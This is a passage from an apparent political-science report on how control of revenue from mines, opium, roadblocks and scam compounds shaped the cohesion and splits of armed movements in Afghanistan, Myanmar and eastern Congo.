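In early July the Taliban detained Fateh and released him after he publicly pledged loyalty, O'Donnell (2026) reports. On 22 July they ordered his gunmen to disarm. By August his men and Taliban forces were fighting openly, and RFE/RL's *Taliban Official Killed As Violence Flares In Northern Afghanistan* linked the infighting to the leadership's efforts to centralize mining revenue. Later that month Taliban-linked media published videos of his surrender, according to Radio Azadi's *طالب چارواکي وايي جمعه خان فاتح وسله کېښوده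 او تسلیم شو* (2026). The infighting did not lead to a lasting split. In an earlier recording attributed to him, Fateh said that he still supported the government and that his differences with it did not amount to a break.

O'Donnell argues that the leadership's attempt to replace local strongmen with central control caused the dispute, and calls mining the catalyst. The two are hard to separate, because the orders that threatened Fateh's income also took away his office and his home district. Ethnicity mattered too. Pashtuns dominate the leadership, and a 20% cut in the security forces in 2025 fell heavily on the north. Of the more than 4,000 commanders and officers dismissed nationwide, about 1,000 came from Badakhshan. Ali (2017), in *The Non-Pashtun Taleban of the North (3)*, found Uzbek and Pashtun Taliban struggling for power in Takhar years before any of them controlled its large gold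 mines.

However, the Taliban's army chief, Fasihuddin Fitrat, is also a Tajik from Badakhshan, and he took the leadership's side. Amu TV reported that Fitrat had earlier persuaded Fateh to promise to disarm his "unauthorized armed men" and return to Zabul. Fitrat owed his position to the leaders in Kandahar, while Fateh had fighters and income in his own valley. Their shared ethnicity cannot explain why they chose differently, but revenue and Fitrat's high office both might.

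Raghistan, another gold district in Badakhshan, offers a second comparison. When Foschini's team interviewed miners in December 2024, local leaders there still chose who could mine and took a share of the profits. One of them, Najib Raghi, had been transferred to Laghman province, a long way to the south, as police chief, but he kept his income from the mines at home and still had a major say over them. The Taliban leadership largely left this arrangement alone, and Foschini reports no revolt by Raghistan's commanders. They seem to have stayed at least nominally loyal as long as the leadership did not try to take their gold. The UN monitors describe a similar bargain at the top of the movement, where powerful figures such as the Haqqanis may do much as they like if they do not endanger its unity.

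By October 2026 the Taliban were replacing police commanders, district governors and intelligence chiefs across Badakhshan, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Launches Widespread Reshuffle Of Civilian & Military Officials In Badakhshan*. The Afghanistan Freedom Front, an armed opposition group led by a former army chief, had expanded its activities in the province since July. Afghanistan International's *Armed Opposition Attacks Undermine Taliban's Security Claims, Says UN Report* links this growth to local grievances. A commander who loses his mine in Badakhshan can now take his men to the armed opposition, an option Ghulam Hussain may not have had in Takhar.

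## Myanmar: the Communist Party's collapse and the armies that followed

Afghan commanders became more independent soon after their foreign money stopped, but the Communist Party of Burma (CPB), once the strongest rebel movement in what is now Myanmar, stayed together for about eleven years after China sharply reduced its support. It then fell apart within weeks in 1989. The loss of aid alone cannot explain the collapse, so something else must have changed during those eleven years.

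### A rebel army made in China

The CPB took up arms in 1948, but by 1975 government troops had destroyed the original party in central Burma. The surviving force, which China had set up along its border in the late 1960s, was made up mostly of hill minorities and several hundred Chinese soldiers. According to The Irrawaddy's *Broadening the Breach* (2000), China gave the CPB more support than any other communist movement in Asia outside Indochina, and within a few years the party held about 20,000 square kilometres.

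The aid went through the party's leaders, mostly ethnic Burman Maoists with an office and a radio station in China, and depended on their friends in Beijing. In 1976 the leaders publicly praised the purge of Deng Xiaoping, who was back in power a year later. In 1978 China recalled its volunteers and made the CPB move its office and radio station to its headquarters at Panghsang, in the Wa Hills. The chairman told his followers that the party must become "self-reliant".

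Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Fault Lines in Sino-Burmese Relations* describes Beijing phasing out material support during the 1980s. The CIA's secret 1982 memo *The Burmese Communist Party* reported that most of the party's arms still came from China. For part of that decade, the leaders could still offer commanders supplies they needed, which helps explain why the party lasted as long as it did.

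### Opium with the party's permission

The party replaced Chinese money with jade smuggling, taxes on hill villages and border trade, and above all opium. According to the CIA memo, the party encouraged farmers to grow poppies, sometimes ordered them to, taxed the shipments and managed the trade through cooperative stores. By 1982 it controlled more than two thirds of the opium in the Golden Triangle, the region where Burma, Laos and Thailand meet.

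Party officials could also sell drugs for their own profit as long as they paid the party's taxes. This fits the report's definition of commander-held revenue with a remittance. In a memo written seven years before the party collapsed, CIA analysts warned that such large personal gains might eventually undermine its unity. The warning is valuable evidence because the analysts could not have fitted it to the outcome, but they also expected the party to keep expanding and to cope with any defections.

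Some of the commanders already had armed followings when they joined the party. *The Moral Economy of Militarism* (Steinmüller 2019) describes men in the Wa Hills who led local militias before the CPB arrived, rose through its ranks and entered the opium trade. They became a new elite during the 1970s and 1980s, rich enough to stop working in the fields.

In 1985 the party's leaders began to punish commanders who dealt privately in drugs, partly to please China. In January 1987 government troops captured Panghsai, a border town where the party had collected much of its customs revenue. The leaders were now asking commanders to give up income while having little to offer them in return, much as LURD's leaders did when they banned diamond mining in Liberia.

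### The mutinies of 1989

The first mutiny began in March 1989, when the commander Pheung Kya-shin broke with the party in Kokang, a mainly ethnic Chinese district with a long history of opium trading. On the night of 16 April, thousands of mutineers stormed Panghsang and seized its armoury, as *The Rise and Fall of the Communist Party of Burma (CPB)* (1990) recounts. The party's leaders fled across the river into China.

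Four armies replaced the CPB. The United Wa State Army (UWSA) was the largest, and the others controlled Kokang, the Mongla area near Laos, and a strip of Kachin State in the far north. All four soon agreed to ceasefires with the government.

Ethnic resentment is a strong rival explanation. Burmans ran the party, but hill minorities made up more than 90% of its troops, and many of those killed were Wa soldiers. The successor armies also formed largely along ethnic lines. However, Burmans had dominated the party since the 1960s, so resentment of them alone cannot explain why the mutiny came in 1989. Steinmüller adds that only three non-Burmans had reached the central leadership by the end of the 1980s, and that these three led the mutiny. If exclusion from power had been the main cause, one might expect the revolt to have started among lower-ranking commanders.

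The armies also did not divide neatly along ethnic lines. The Mongla army, led by Lin Mingxian, a former Chinese Red Guard and Pheung's son-in-law, recruited from several minorities. Each army inherited a military region with its own trade routes, so a split by region would have looked much like a split by ethnicity.

Revenue probably allowed commanders to do without the party's leaders, and ethnicity made it easy for soldiers to follow their commanders in mutiny. Kokang, which had established opium merchants, mutinied first, which supports the point about revenue. But the party had also lost territory, and by 1989 few people in Myanmar or China still believed in its Maoism. As with ULIMO's split, nobody has compared the choices of richer and poorer commanders from the same ethnic group.

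### What the Wa leadership controls

The UWSA began as a breakaway faction and has not had a major split since. ISP-Myanmar's *United Wa State Party (UWSP)* (2025) calls it the richest of the country's ethnic armed organizations, with income from tin, rare earths, casinos and other businesses. Almost all of this money comes from its own territory, and many of its commanders are personally wealthy.

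The leadership controls who may mine, even where it does not collect the proceeds first. Steinmüller reports that the central government of the Wa State grants the most valuable mining rights, for tin, lead and gold, directly to army regiments. Commanders invest in plantations, gem stones, shops and drugs, often with Chinese partners, and personally provide much of the money for local roads and buildings. Commanders hold the income from a regiment's mine, but the regiment has the mine only because the leadership assigned it, so the leadership has something to withhold without needing a large treasury.

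The Wa leadership has tested several times whether commanders respect this control. It banned opium growing in 2005, and by most accounts the ban largely held. In August 2023 it ordered all tin mining to stop, although the Wa mines were among the most important in the world. China's imports of tin ore from Myanmar fell steeply, and the leadership did not issue new licences for the main mining area until 2025. It could hardly have enforced this order if commanders had owned the mines in practice. It must also have helped that China was the main buyer, because ore is bulky and has to pass through a few border crossings.

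The UWSA lacks the Islamic State's careful records. *Conscription by Capture in the Wa State of Myanmar* (Steinmüller 2019) describes a civil government so weak that the local census is unreliable and the army finds conscripts by capturing people, sometimes taking their relatives hostage. Soldiers' strongest ties are to commanders, whose large households take in poor relatives and young people from their home villages. These ties ought to make it easier for a commander to leave with his men.

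The UWSA's leadership has weakened some local ties by moving people. After helping defeat the drug trafficker Khun Sa, the UWSA forced about 120,000 villagers to move to newly won land on the Thai border, several hundred kilometres away. It said they needed new livelihoods after giving up opium. Steinmüller argues that the move destroyed local loyalties and made the settlers depend on the army for protection. The southern territory could still have become a separate power, because Wei Xuegang, an ethnic Chinese trafficker, built a business empire and commanded troops there. However, he stayed in the UWSA.

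Shared ethnicity may also have helped hold the UWSA together, since about 80% of the Wa State's people are Wa. But many leading figures have Chinese backgrounds, according to USIP's *The United Wa State Army and Burma's Peace Process* (2019), so ethnic solidarity cannot be the whole explanation. China supplies weapons and most of the outside investment, and villagers told Steinmüller that without the army, the Burmese would overrun and exploit them. The front with the government has also barely moved since 1989, the kind of stalemate in which Woldemariam expects movements to stay united.

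Kokang's army came from the same party as the Wa army, relied on the same drug trade and signed a similar ceasefire, but it divided. Pheung lost power to the rival Yang family in the early 1990s and later regained it, but in 2009 his deputy Bai Suocheng sided with the government against him. Kokang's leading families had competed since colonial times, while the Wa commanders who took power in 1989 had no such established rivals. This supports Staniland's emphasis on older relationships, although the government was also more successful at buying allies in Kokang.

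### Khun Sa's border tax and the mutiny of 1995

Khun Sa, whose army bought and refined much of the CPB's opium, had the kind of revenue that should keep commanders obedient. *The Rise of the Bo* (Buchanan 2017) explains that Khun Sa did not need to own the poppy fields, scattered across remote hills, because caravans had to leave Burma by a few mountain trails to Thailand. His men guarded the trails, taxed the opium and charged heroin refineries for protection. In 1989 he told a reporter that taxing the refineries earned him over $200 million a year.

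He also used this control to absorb a rival movement. In the early 1980s he surrounded the headquarters of Kornzurng, a respected Shan nationalist commander, and cut off his trade. Short of money, Kornzurng accepted a merger in 1985, and the combined force became the Mong Tai Army (MTA). According to the journalist Bertil Lintner, in *Doing Wrong to Do Good*, many other Shan nationalists had no interest in Khun Sa's drug trade but joined because he had power and money. By the early 1990s the MTA had between 20,000 and 30,000 soldiers, including reserves.

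In 1995 an officer called Gun Yod led more than 1,000 soldiers out of the MTA and founded the Shan State National Army. He accused Chinese businessmen of using the Shan cause to hide their drug trade. Khun Sa, who had a Chinese father, had avoided attacking government troops, and many Shan officers doubted that he meant to fight for independence. Khun Sa held the main revenue before the split, and there is no good evidence that Gun Yod had a comparable income. Gun Yod objected to how the movement made and used its money, not to a share that he owed.

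This counts against the idea that a rich leader is safe from splits, though by 1995 Khun Sa was losing his ability to reward or punish people. The ceasefires with the CPB's successors had given traffickers other places to refine heroin, and government and UWSA troops had surrounded his base at Homong. Buchanan describes villagers selling opium to a rival gang in 1993, and miners at a ruby mine refusing to pay Khun Sa's tax. His troops killed more than 100 civilians there. He surrendered in January 1996 in return for an amnesty, a secure home in Rangoon and business concessions.

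Buchanan argues more generally that opium cannot explain the power of Burma's strongmen. Ethnic Chinese traffickers often had plenty of money but could not get Shan villagers to accept their authority, while Shan commanders had willing followers but too little money. Khun Sa had both for about ten years. He won Shan support by speaking the language without an accent, paying for temples and schools, and recruiting nationalists such as Kornzurng. By Buchanan's account, the MTA lost its Shan units when they stopped believing in Khun Sa. Running out of money would have made this worse, but Gun Yod's men left while Khun Sa was still rich.

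### The Karen soldiers who left in 1994

The Karen National Union (KNU), which has fought the government since 1949, split the year before the MTA did. For decades the KNU had funded itself through logging and taxes at crossings into Thailand. Its brigades raised much of their own money, and the central leadership also took income from the border gates, but government offensives from 1984 captured many of the gates. The soldiers who mutinied in December 1994 controlled almost none of this income.

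Some Buddhists in the Karen National Union (KNU), whose leaders were mostly Christian, complained that Christian officers treated them badly and kept the better posts. They also complained that the KNU had obstructed U Thuzana, a monk who was building pagodas in its territory. They founded the Democratic Karen Buddhist Army (DKBA) and accepted weapons and supplies from the government. In January 1995 they helped government troops capture the KNU's headquarters at Manerplaw.

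The DKBA's origin is therefore poor evidence for the revenue argument, because ordinary soldiers started the mutiny, not a commander protecting his income. Shortages may have made the soldiers angrier, especially if they believed their officers lived well. But the government's help explains how they survived the break, just as Khartoum's arms helped the commanders at Nasir survive theirs in Sudan.

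The DKBA's commanders acquired road tolls, logging businesses and land after they had left, and this income later helped divide the DKBA. In 2010 most of its units agreed to join a Border Guard Force (BGF) under the government army. One commander, Saw Lah Pwe, refused, and his men briefly seized parts of the border town of Myawaddy. His faction later took the name Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, which is also abbreviated DKBA. The immediate dispute was over accepting government army officers and orders, but both sides could pay their own fighters.

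### How a ceasefire becomes a business

From 1989 the government offered rebel groups ceasefires that let them keep their weapons and most of their territory, postpone political questions and do business. Kevin Woods, who studies land and conflict in Myanmar, called the resulting system "ceasefire capitalism". In his account, the army used land and resource concessions to extend its control over places it had not conquered. Companies, many of them Chinese, supplied the capital, and rebel leaders and local businessmen took a share.

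A commander with a licence depends on the government more than one who has captured a mine. He needs its permission to move timber on government roads and export it legally, and a company will not invest in a sawmill that the air force may bomb. If he returns to war, he loses the business, so he has a reason to stay out of his former comrades' wars. In terms of the earlier inequality, the ceasefire also means that he loses less by leaving them. The government can offer the same terms to a single brigade, whose commander then no longer needs his leader to negotiate for him.

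Two brigades show how this can work. In 1991 the Fourth Brigade of the Kachin Independence Army agreed to a separate ceasefire in northern Shan State, three years before the rest of the movement. In 2007 Htain Maung, who had commanded the KNU's Seventh Brigade, took several hundred people into a separate peace and later did business under it. Both brigades were also under military pressure, so safety may have mattered more than money.

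Business deals that enrich leaders can turn their subordinates against them. After the main Kachin ceasefire of 1994, logging and mining deals enriched some senior figures, and in 2001 younger officers removed the chairman, Zau Mai, amid complaints about corruption and his closeness to the government. Seventeen years of concessions had weakened the leaders' reputation by the time the ceasefire collapsed in 2011, but most of the movement went back to war together.

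### Scam compounds and the Karen National Army

Saw Chit Thu, who led the Karen BGF, found a much larger business than logging. From 2017 a Chinese-run company built a new town on his land at Shwe Kokko, on the river that forms the Thai border. The town became a centre for casinos and then for online fraud, in which workers, many of them trafficked, cheat people around the world out of their savings. When the United States imposed sanctions on Saw Chit Thu and two of his sons in May 2025, it accused his force of leasing land to criminal groups, selling them electricity and guarding the scam compounds.

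Saw Chit Thu's income made him hard to dismiss. Early in 2021 the government army tried to make him and other senior officers resign over Shwe Kokko, and many of their men offered to resign with them. The army dropped the matter around the time of its coup that February. In early 2024 Saw Chit Thu announced that his force would no longer accept army pay, and it became the Karen National Army (KNA). This is a clear example of a commander giving up a superior's money because he no longer needs it.

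The KNA still did not join the rebellion. In April 2024 the army lost Myawaddy, and with it control of about 60% of Myanmar's cross-border trade, by the estimate in ISP-Myanmar's *Unpacking the Political Economy of Myanmar's Civil War* (2024). The KNA sheltered the defeated soldiers and then helped the army return. It was better off autonomous under a weak government, because a complete break would have exposed its buildings to air strikes and a rebel victory might have closed them.

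Orders to end the fraud have mostly moved it elsewhere. In May 2024 the BGF told foreign scam operators to leave its area by 31 October, according to Karen News' *BGF Militia leader Instructs Foreign Scammers to Leave their Myawaddy Shwe Kokko* (2024). The BGF had bought land for another complex the year before. Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reports that by September 2026 KNA soldiers were escorting operators from Shwe Kokko to that complex, near Kyawkayhta village, where the KNU had banned such buildings. Karen News' *Buildings suspected of telecom scam use under construction in Hlaingbwe* (2026) reports that KNA troops were also guarding construction of a suspected scam site at Saw Chit Thu's birthplace.

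Unlike a tin mine, a fraud business can leave a commander who charges too much or protects it badly, so armed groups on the border can compete for the same tenants. In July 2026 the junta told the leaders of Saw Lah Pwe's old faction, the DKBA, to cut their ties with the scam compounds. After air strikes near Kyaukkhet, one of the DKBA's main scam centres, thousands of workers moved towards the group's headquarters, and DKBA officers arranged transport for some of them, according to Karen News' *Thousands of Foreign Telecom Scam Workers Relocate Amid Junta Airstrikes in Myawaddy* (2026). The BBC's Burmese service reported that the DKBA itself had given the operators until 28 July to leave Kyaukkhet.

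The KNU has struggled to stop the scam business even on land it claims. After it closed compounds at Minletpan, operators began building at Thaybawboe, which the DKBA controls but the KNU lists in its land registry. A DKBA spokesman said the KNU had agreed to a temporary stay. A local KNU official said the township could only watch, and that stopping the work would require action by the district or the brigades (Karen News, *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation*, 2026). If the spokesman was right, part of the KNU had approved construction that another part opposed.

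On 27 November 2026, junta troops, police and immigration officers raided three compounds in a KNA-controlled part of Myawaddy and detained more than 150 people. An eyewitness quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026) said the raiders took the detainees to the BGF's own liaison office, while other workers sought shelter near BGF checkpoints. The KNA made no public comment. The junta can evidently enter KNA territory, but earlier raids drove operators to other sites under the KNA's protection.

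Whether the case supports the argument about division or the one about unity depends on which organization a researcher treats as the movement. For the government army, the scam money is commander-held revenue, and it has produced the autonomy that the argument about division predicts. Within the KNA, much of it seems to reach Saw Chit Thu and his close associates first, which makes it leader-held and may help keep his battalions together.

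### Resistance groups since the 2021 coup

The coup of February 2021 led to hundreds of new armed groups. That April, ousted legislators and their allies formed the National Unity Government, which sold bonds and lottery tickets to supporters at home and abroad and used some of the money to arm its People's Defence Forces. Many local groups raised their own money from donations, village collections and road tolls, and some never accepted the government's command. Disputes over revenue seem likely under these conditions, but the published evidence consists mostly of news reports and complaints by traders, and few groups have made their accounts public.

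The best-known split in the Karen movement since the coup had another cause. The KNU removed Nerdah Mya, a son of its former leader Bo Mya, after men under his command killed 25 people they accused of spying. He founded the Kawthoolei Army in 2022. Around the start of 2026 he announced a separate Kawthoolei Republic (Karen News, *DKBA rejects reports of new telecom scam compound constructions in Payathonzu*, 2026).

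Chin State, on the Indian border, offers a clearer example of fighting over a source of income. In July 2025 two groups founded after the coup, the Chin National Defence Force and the Chinland Defence Force-Hualngoram, fought near Rikhawdar, a town on the main trade route to the Indian state of Mizoram. Thousands of people fled across the border. Whoever holds the town can tax the trade, but the two groups also belonged to rival alliances that disagreed about who should govern Chin State. That dispute makes it harder to tell whether the tolls themselves caused the conflict.

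## Eastern Congo: local militias and a central treasury side by side

M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda supports, charges coltan traders in eastern Congo by the kilogram and has them pay at a bank. The militias that fight M23 alongside the Congolese army mostly live off whatever mine or road they hold, and they often fight one another. Both sides operate in North and South Kivu and tax many of the same minerals, so comparing them rules out more alternative explanations than comparing movements from different wars. The main difficulty with this comparison is that Rwandan soldiers might keep M23 together even if its treasury were empty.

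### Roadblocks, coltan and gold

A commander can profit from a mine without owning it. Ore leaves by bicycle, by motorbike or on people's backs, often along the only passable track, where a few armed men can charge for passage. allAfrica's *Violence, Profit, and the Economy Sustaining Eastern Congo's Endless War* (2026) describes a checkpoint in Fizi territory, South Kivu, where Congolese soldiers charge 50 cents for each bicycle loaded with ore. At least 4,000 pass every day, which brings in $2,000, or about $60,000 a month.

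The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, counted 798 roadblocks in the two Kivu provinces for its 2017 survey *Everything That Moves Will Be Taxed*. The army ran more of them than any rebel group. Peer Schouten, who led the survey, argues in *Roadblock Politics* (2022) that power in Central Africa has long come more from controlling narrow points on trade routes than from controlling territory or production. A roadblock is about the easiest source of independent income for a commander, since it requires no digging, machinery or buyer. A leader who wanted to collect that income centrally would need a trustworthy clerk at every roadblock.

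Armed groups' ability to tax a good also depends on how easily people can hide it. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra reconstructed which armed groups had controlled villages and mines in eastern Congo over many years, and compared what they did when mineral prices rose. Coltan, the ore of the metal tantalum, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price soared in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, protected them and taxed the ore as it left. Miners can hide gold in their clothes, so when the gold price rose, armed groups instead settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, sold permits to work in the mines, taxed residents and set up simple administrations.

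The study shows where armed groups settled, but not which of their members kept the money. Still, it suggests that coltan income is easier for a leader to control than gold income. He can put a scale on the road out of the mine and count sacks. To tax gold, he needs people who know the households and shops in each mining village, and they may be closer to the local commander than to him. A movement funded by coltan should therefore be easier to hold together than an otherwise similar one funded by gold.

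Gold is also harder for outsiders to trace. The allAfrica article cites research on the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that required companies to report where their minerals came from. After it took effect, conflict fell in territories that produced tin, tantalum and tungsten but rose in those that produced gold. The article also cites a 2024 study which found that when the Congolese state cut off rebels' tax income by force, the rebels started stealing from civilians instead. Lidow's model would predict this for a commander who no longer expects to keep his district.

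### The Wazalendo

The militias on the government's side call themselves Wazalendo, Swahili for "patriots". Many predate the current war. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper citing UN experts, the government formed an official auxiliary force in September 2023 from selected Wazalendo groups in North Kivu. Many other militias adopted the name.

The Standard describes one of these groups at Mwala, a gold-mining village in Tanganyika province, south of the Kivus. About a hundred fighters, most of them from South Kivu, guard a mine run by a Chinese company and say they earn $100 to $150 a month each. Their commander, Claude, said they bought their own weapons and ammunition. Residents said the fighters extorted money from them. The group belongs to a larger militia, the Bishambuke, which demands about $1,500 a month from companies that cross its territory. Locals also link the militia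 to kidnappings for ransom.

At those rates, the wages at Mwala total $10,000 to $15,000 a month. Claude's group could probably survive without help from the government or the Bishambuke's leaders, but not without the company. It is less clear who holds the money within the group. If the company pays Claude, he can withhold a fighter's wages, but if it pays each man directly, the fighters need the company more than they need Claude.

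UN experts found that the government gave the Wazalendo about $300,000 a month, according to Kamanzi (2026), *Tshisekedi Government Sustaining Anti-Rwandan Groups While Publicly Disavowing Them*. Split among, say, 10,000 fighters, that would be $30 each, far less than the guards at Mwala earn. A commander who disobeyed the government would therefore lose little pay, but he might lose weapons and protection from arrest.

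Local income may have kept the Wazalendo militias from uniting, because a commander who feeds his own men has little reason to hand them over to someone else. It cannot have split the Wazalendo, who were never a single movement, but clashes between the militias still count as infighting.

### What the militias fight about

The clearest recent fight over revenue took place on 13 October 2026 at Lengwe, a village in Tanganyika. According to local sources quoted by allAfrica, Wazalendo fighters stopped a vehicle carrying gold bars from a nearby mine and demanded that the Chinese passengers open the cargo. The soldiers guarding the passengers refused, and the argument turned into a gunfight that killed two militiamen. The soldiers and the Wazalendo were allies in the war against M23.

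allAfrica's *Deux civils tués à la suite des combats entre deux factions Wazalendo* reports that two Wazalendo factions fought in Shabunda, South Kivu, in early 2026, killing two people in a week. Placide Wenda, the local member of parliament, said the dispute began when the reorganization of a local command excluded some of the militia leaders. Factions then accused their rivals of joining the enemy, which Wenda called a pretext for attacks and for taking control of mining areas.

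The deadliest of these cases, which has no reported cause, was the fighting between rival Wazalendo groups led by Kirikicho Mirimba and Musubao Kalimba. Their men fought regularly for about 18 months. Between 15 and 18 February 2026, their clashes in Kalehe territory, South Kivu, killed 14 civilians, and fighters raped seven women, according to allAfrica (2026). The army arrested both leaders in Walikale on 16 March and said they would answer to military courts.

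Kirikicho had long faced accusations of taxing gold, tin and coltan mines, as well as markets and roads. There is no published evidence of a dispute between him and Musubao over a particular mine or road, so this income may not be why they fought. Kirikicho's militia is also mostly Tembo, and the two men may have competed for recruits or for recognition by the army. In Kailo, further west, the army recaptured three villages from Wazalendo in January 2026. allAfrica's *Les FARDC reprennent le contrôle plusieurs villages occupés par les Wazalendo* gives no reason for that fighting either.

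Of these four conflicts, only the one at Lengwe was clearly about revenue, and four news reports are too few to estimate how common such fights are. Journalists also tend to report the incident that started the shooting, so they may miss an older dispute over tolls. Sánchez de la Sierra's use of price changes suggests a better test. If militias fight over mines, clashes should become more frequent near gold mines, but not elsewhere, when the gold price rises.

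Whatever their causes, these rivalries helped M23. After taking Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, M23 advanced south against Wazalendo groups weakened by internal rivalries, according to the UN's *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025).

### How M23 collects its money

M23 takes its name from a peace agreement that the Congolese government and the CNDP signed on 23 March 2009. Many of M23's founders came from the CNDP. It began its current rebellion in 2021, captured the mining town of Rubaya in April 2024, and took Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. Its political alliance is the Alliance Fleuve Congo (AFC).

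UN experts estimated in 2024 that M23 collected at least $800,000 a month from mineral levies at Rubaya. About 120 tonnes of Rubaya coltan reached Rwanda every four weeks. If nearly all the money came from that coltan, the levy was between $6 and $7 a kilogram. To raise as much from checkpoints like the one in Fizi, M23 would need about thirteen of them and would have to rely on the soldiers at each one to hand over the cash.

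According to The New Humanitarian, republished by allAfrica, checkpoints west of Goma weigh the loads, and traders then pay the levy, a fee per kilogram, at a bank in Gisenyi, just across the Rwandan border. The men at the scale do not need to handle the money. They could still take a bribe to record a lower weight, but reweighing the load would expose the fraud. The revenue therefore seems to bypass local commanders. It is less certain that M23's leaders control all of it, because the bank is in Rwanda, their patron.

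M23 also controls who may trade. A former member of a mining cooperative said that traders and miners seen as hostile had gradually lost their place in the business, and that no one could work without the movement's recognition. Elsewhere, M23 taxes trucks, motorbike taxis, shops and cross-border trade. It has reopened a state savings bank and created its own financial regulator, though many residents do not trust the bank with their money. The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) describes a parallel state with its own courts, tax offices and security services. By then M23 controlled the industrial gold mine at Twangiza and nearly half of South Kivu's tin ore and coltan production.

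Rubaya has been under both systems. A pro-government militia called PARECO-FF controlled mines in the area from 2022 to early 2024 and demanded fees from the miners, according to the US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on the militia in August 2025. The coltan was the same before and after M23 arrived, so ease of taxation alone cannot explain why a central system developed. M23 also held the road to the border and had an organization able to run the levy.

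The Rubaya levies could not support M23 on their own. Africanews reports a 2026 UN estimate that the movement had about 30,000 fighters. At that size, $800,000 a month would come to about $27 per fighter, before any spending on ammunition or fuel. M23 also needs its other taxes, the labour and food it demands from residents, and Rwanda's support.

### Rwandan troops and M23's unity

UN experts estimated that 14,000 to 18,000 Rwandan soldiers were in the Kivus in late 2025, roughly one for every two M23 fighters. The experts found no evidence of significant withdrawals afterwards, according to the Associated Press' *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (2026). Africanews names the Rwandan generals who reportedly commanded forces in each province. Rwanda denies directly supporting M23 and says it acts in eastern Congo to protect itself from Hutu fighters.

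An M23 commander who kept the coltan money would therefore risk punishment by a foreign army as well as by his own leader. He would also struggle to sell the ore, since much of it leaves through Rwanda. Behalal (2026), in *Violence for Sale*, calls coltan Rwanda's de facto reward for its part in the conflict. Rwanda thus has its own reasons to keep M23 united and the mineral trade in a few hands, which could produce both M23's central revenue and its cohesion.

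Recruitment and training also differ. M23 has absorbed thousands of former government soldiers, police and Wazalendo, and UN experts report that all its recruits go through military and ideological training. If former Wazalendo obey orders in M23 after years of ignoring them elsewhere, their character alone cannot explain the change. It could come from pay, training, fear of Rwanda's soldiers or a combination of these.

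A partial Rwandan withdrawal would allow a better test of whether central revenue keeps M23 commanders obedient. If it does, commanders in the districts the troops left should stay obedient while traders continue to pay through the bank. If those commanders started taxing the mines for themselves, that would mean the troops had mattered more than the revenue.

The UN experts' 2025 final report describes tensions within M23 over appointments, which revived old divisions between factions aligned with Rwanda and those aligned with Uganda. Rwanda also gradually sidelined Corneille Nangaa, the head of the AFC, mainly because he wanted to march on the capital, Kinshasa. These disputes were over positions and war aims, and had not led to a split by the time of the report.

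### Makenga against Ntaganda in 2013

The first M23 rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, split. Bosco Ntaganda had replaced Laurent Nkunda as head of the CNDP in 2009, and some officers still loyal to Nkunda, including Sultani Makenga, who became M23's military commander, never accepted him. In late February 2013, days after eleven African countries signed a peace framework for the region, Makenga's faction dismissed the movement's political president, Jean-Marie Runiga, who was close to Ntaganda. It accused Runiga of embezzlement and causing ethnic division, among other things.

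The two factions fought until mid-March. Makenga won, Runiga and about 700 fighters fled to Rwanda, and Ntaganda surrendered at the American embassy in Kigali. The losing faction did not survive as a separate armed group. The Congolese army and a UN brigade defeated Makenga's weakened force that November.

M23 already taxed trade at the Bunagana border crossing, so a central source of income did not prevent the break. The embezzlement charge suggests that money was part of the quarrel, although it was also a convenient accusation against a rival. The older feud between supporters of Nkunda and Ntaganda better explains who joined which side. Ntaganda also had reason to fear that a peace deal would send him to the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for his arrest.

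Rwanda influenced the outcome. UN experts reported later in 2013 that Rwandan officers had helped Makenga, while Ntaganda's men ran short of ammunition. A commander with plenty of money and his own supplier might have held out longer.

### How the RCD became six groups

The Congolese Rally for Democracy (RCD) began the Second Congo War in August 1998 with Rwandan and Ugandan support, and by June 2003 it had split into six groups. The Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), which only Uganda sponsored, never split during the war. *In the balance* (Tamm 2019) explains the difference using interviews with senior rebels, including four of the five presidents of the RCD and its first offshoot. The argument extends Tamm's earlier work on the balance of power between leaders and their rivals.

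The RCD's first president was Ernest Wamba dia Wamba, a history and philosophy professor. He had little power because Rwandan officers commanded the troops and Rwanda's government controlled the budget. As Rwanda and Uganda fell out, he moved to Kisangani and replaced his Rwandan bodyguards with Ugandans. In May 1999 his rivals deposed him at a meeting in Goma. Uganda flew him out, and his supporters left by road with Ugandan troops. Former leaders on both sides told Tamm that the RCD could not have split without Uganda's help.

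In the larger, Rwandan-backed RCD, Rwanda controlled the fuel, money and heavy weapons, and the group did not split again. In August 2002 the RCD's military leaders tried to overthrow the group's president because they were unhappy with how he handled money, but Rwandan officials persuaded them to reconcile with him. In the MLC, only the leader, Jean-Pierre Bemba, dealt with Uganda's president, so his subordinates could not seek Ugandan support for themselves.

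Tamm compared several theories against ten outcomes in these groups: five splits, three takeovers without a split and two periods of unity under the same leader. The theories about natural resources came from Jeremy Weinstein and from Lidow.

| Explanation | Outcomes it fits, of ten | Outcomes with strong evidence for the proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| How foreign sponsors allocate support | 10 | 9 |
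| Pre-war social ties | 8 | 5 |
| Natural resources, geography or battlefield results (each taken separately) | 5 or 6 | 3 at most |

The revenue argument gets five or six of the ten cases right, about what tossing a coin would achieve, so these cases count against it. The sponsorship theory gets all ten right, but Tamm developed it partly from the same cases and so does not present that score as a test. The outcomes are also closely connected, since the same governments and many of the same men appear in several cases.

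One of the five splits came close to fitting the revenue argument. In June 2000 Roger Lumbala took over units of Wamba's group at Bafwasende, an area with small diamond mines, and formed the RCD-National with about 70 fighters by his own count. A former colleague told Tamm that it was entirely a business venture. But Lumbala had no local following, and he reached Bafwasende on a Ugandan aircraft, under the protection of Ugandan officers who wanted a share of the business. The diamonds gave him a reason to break away, but without the officers a local strongman would probably have ousted him.

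Tamm also notes that rebel groups with foreign troops on their side are much less likely to split than those that receive only other foreign support, and that the RCD was an exception because its sponsors became enemies. M23 now has thousands of foreign soldiers beside it and one dominant sponsor. On Tamm's theory, it should stay united even if its commanders kept all the mining revenue.

### The NDC and its successors

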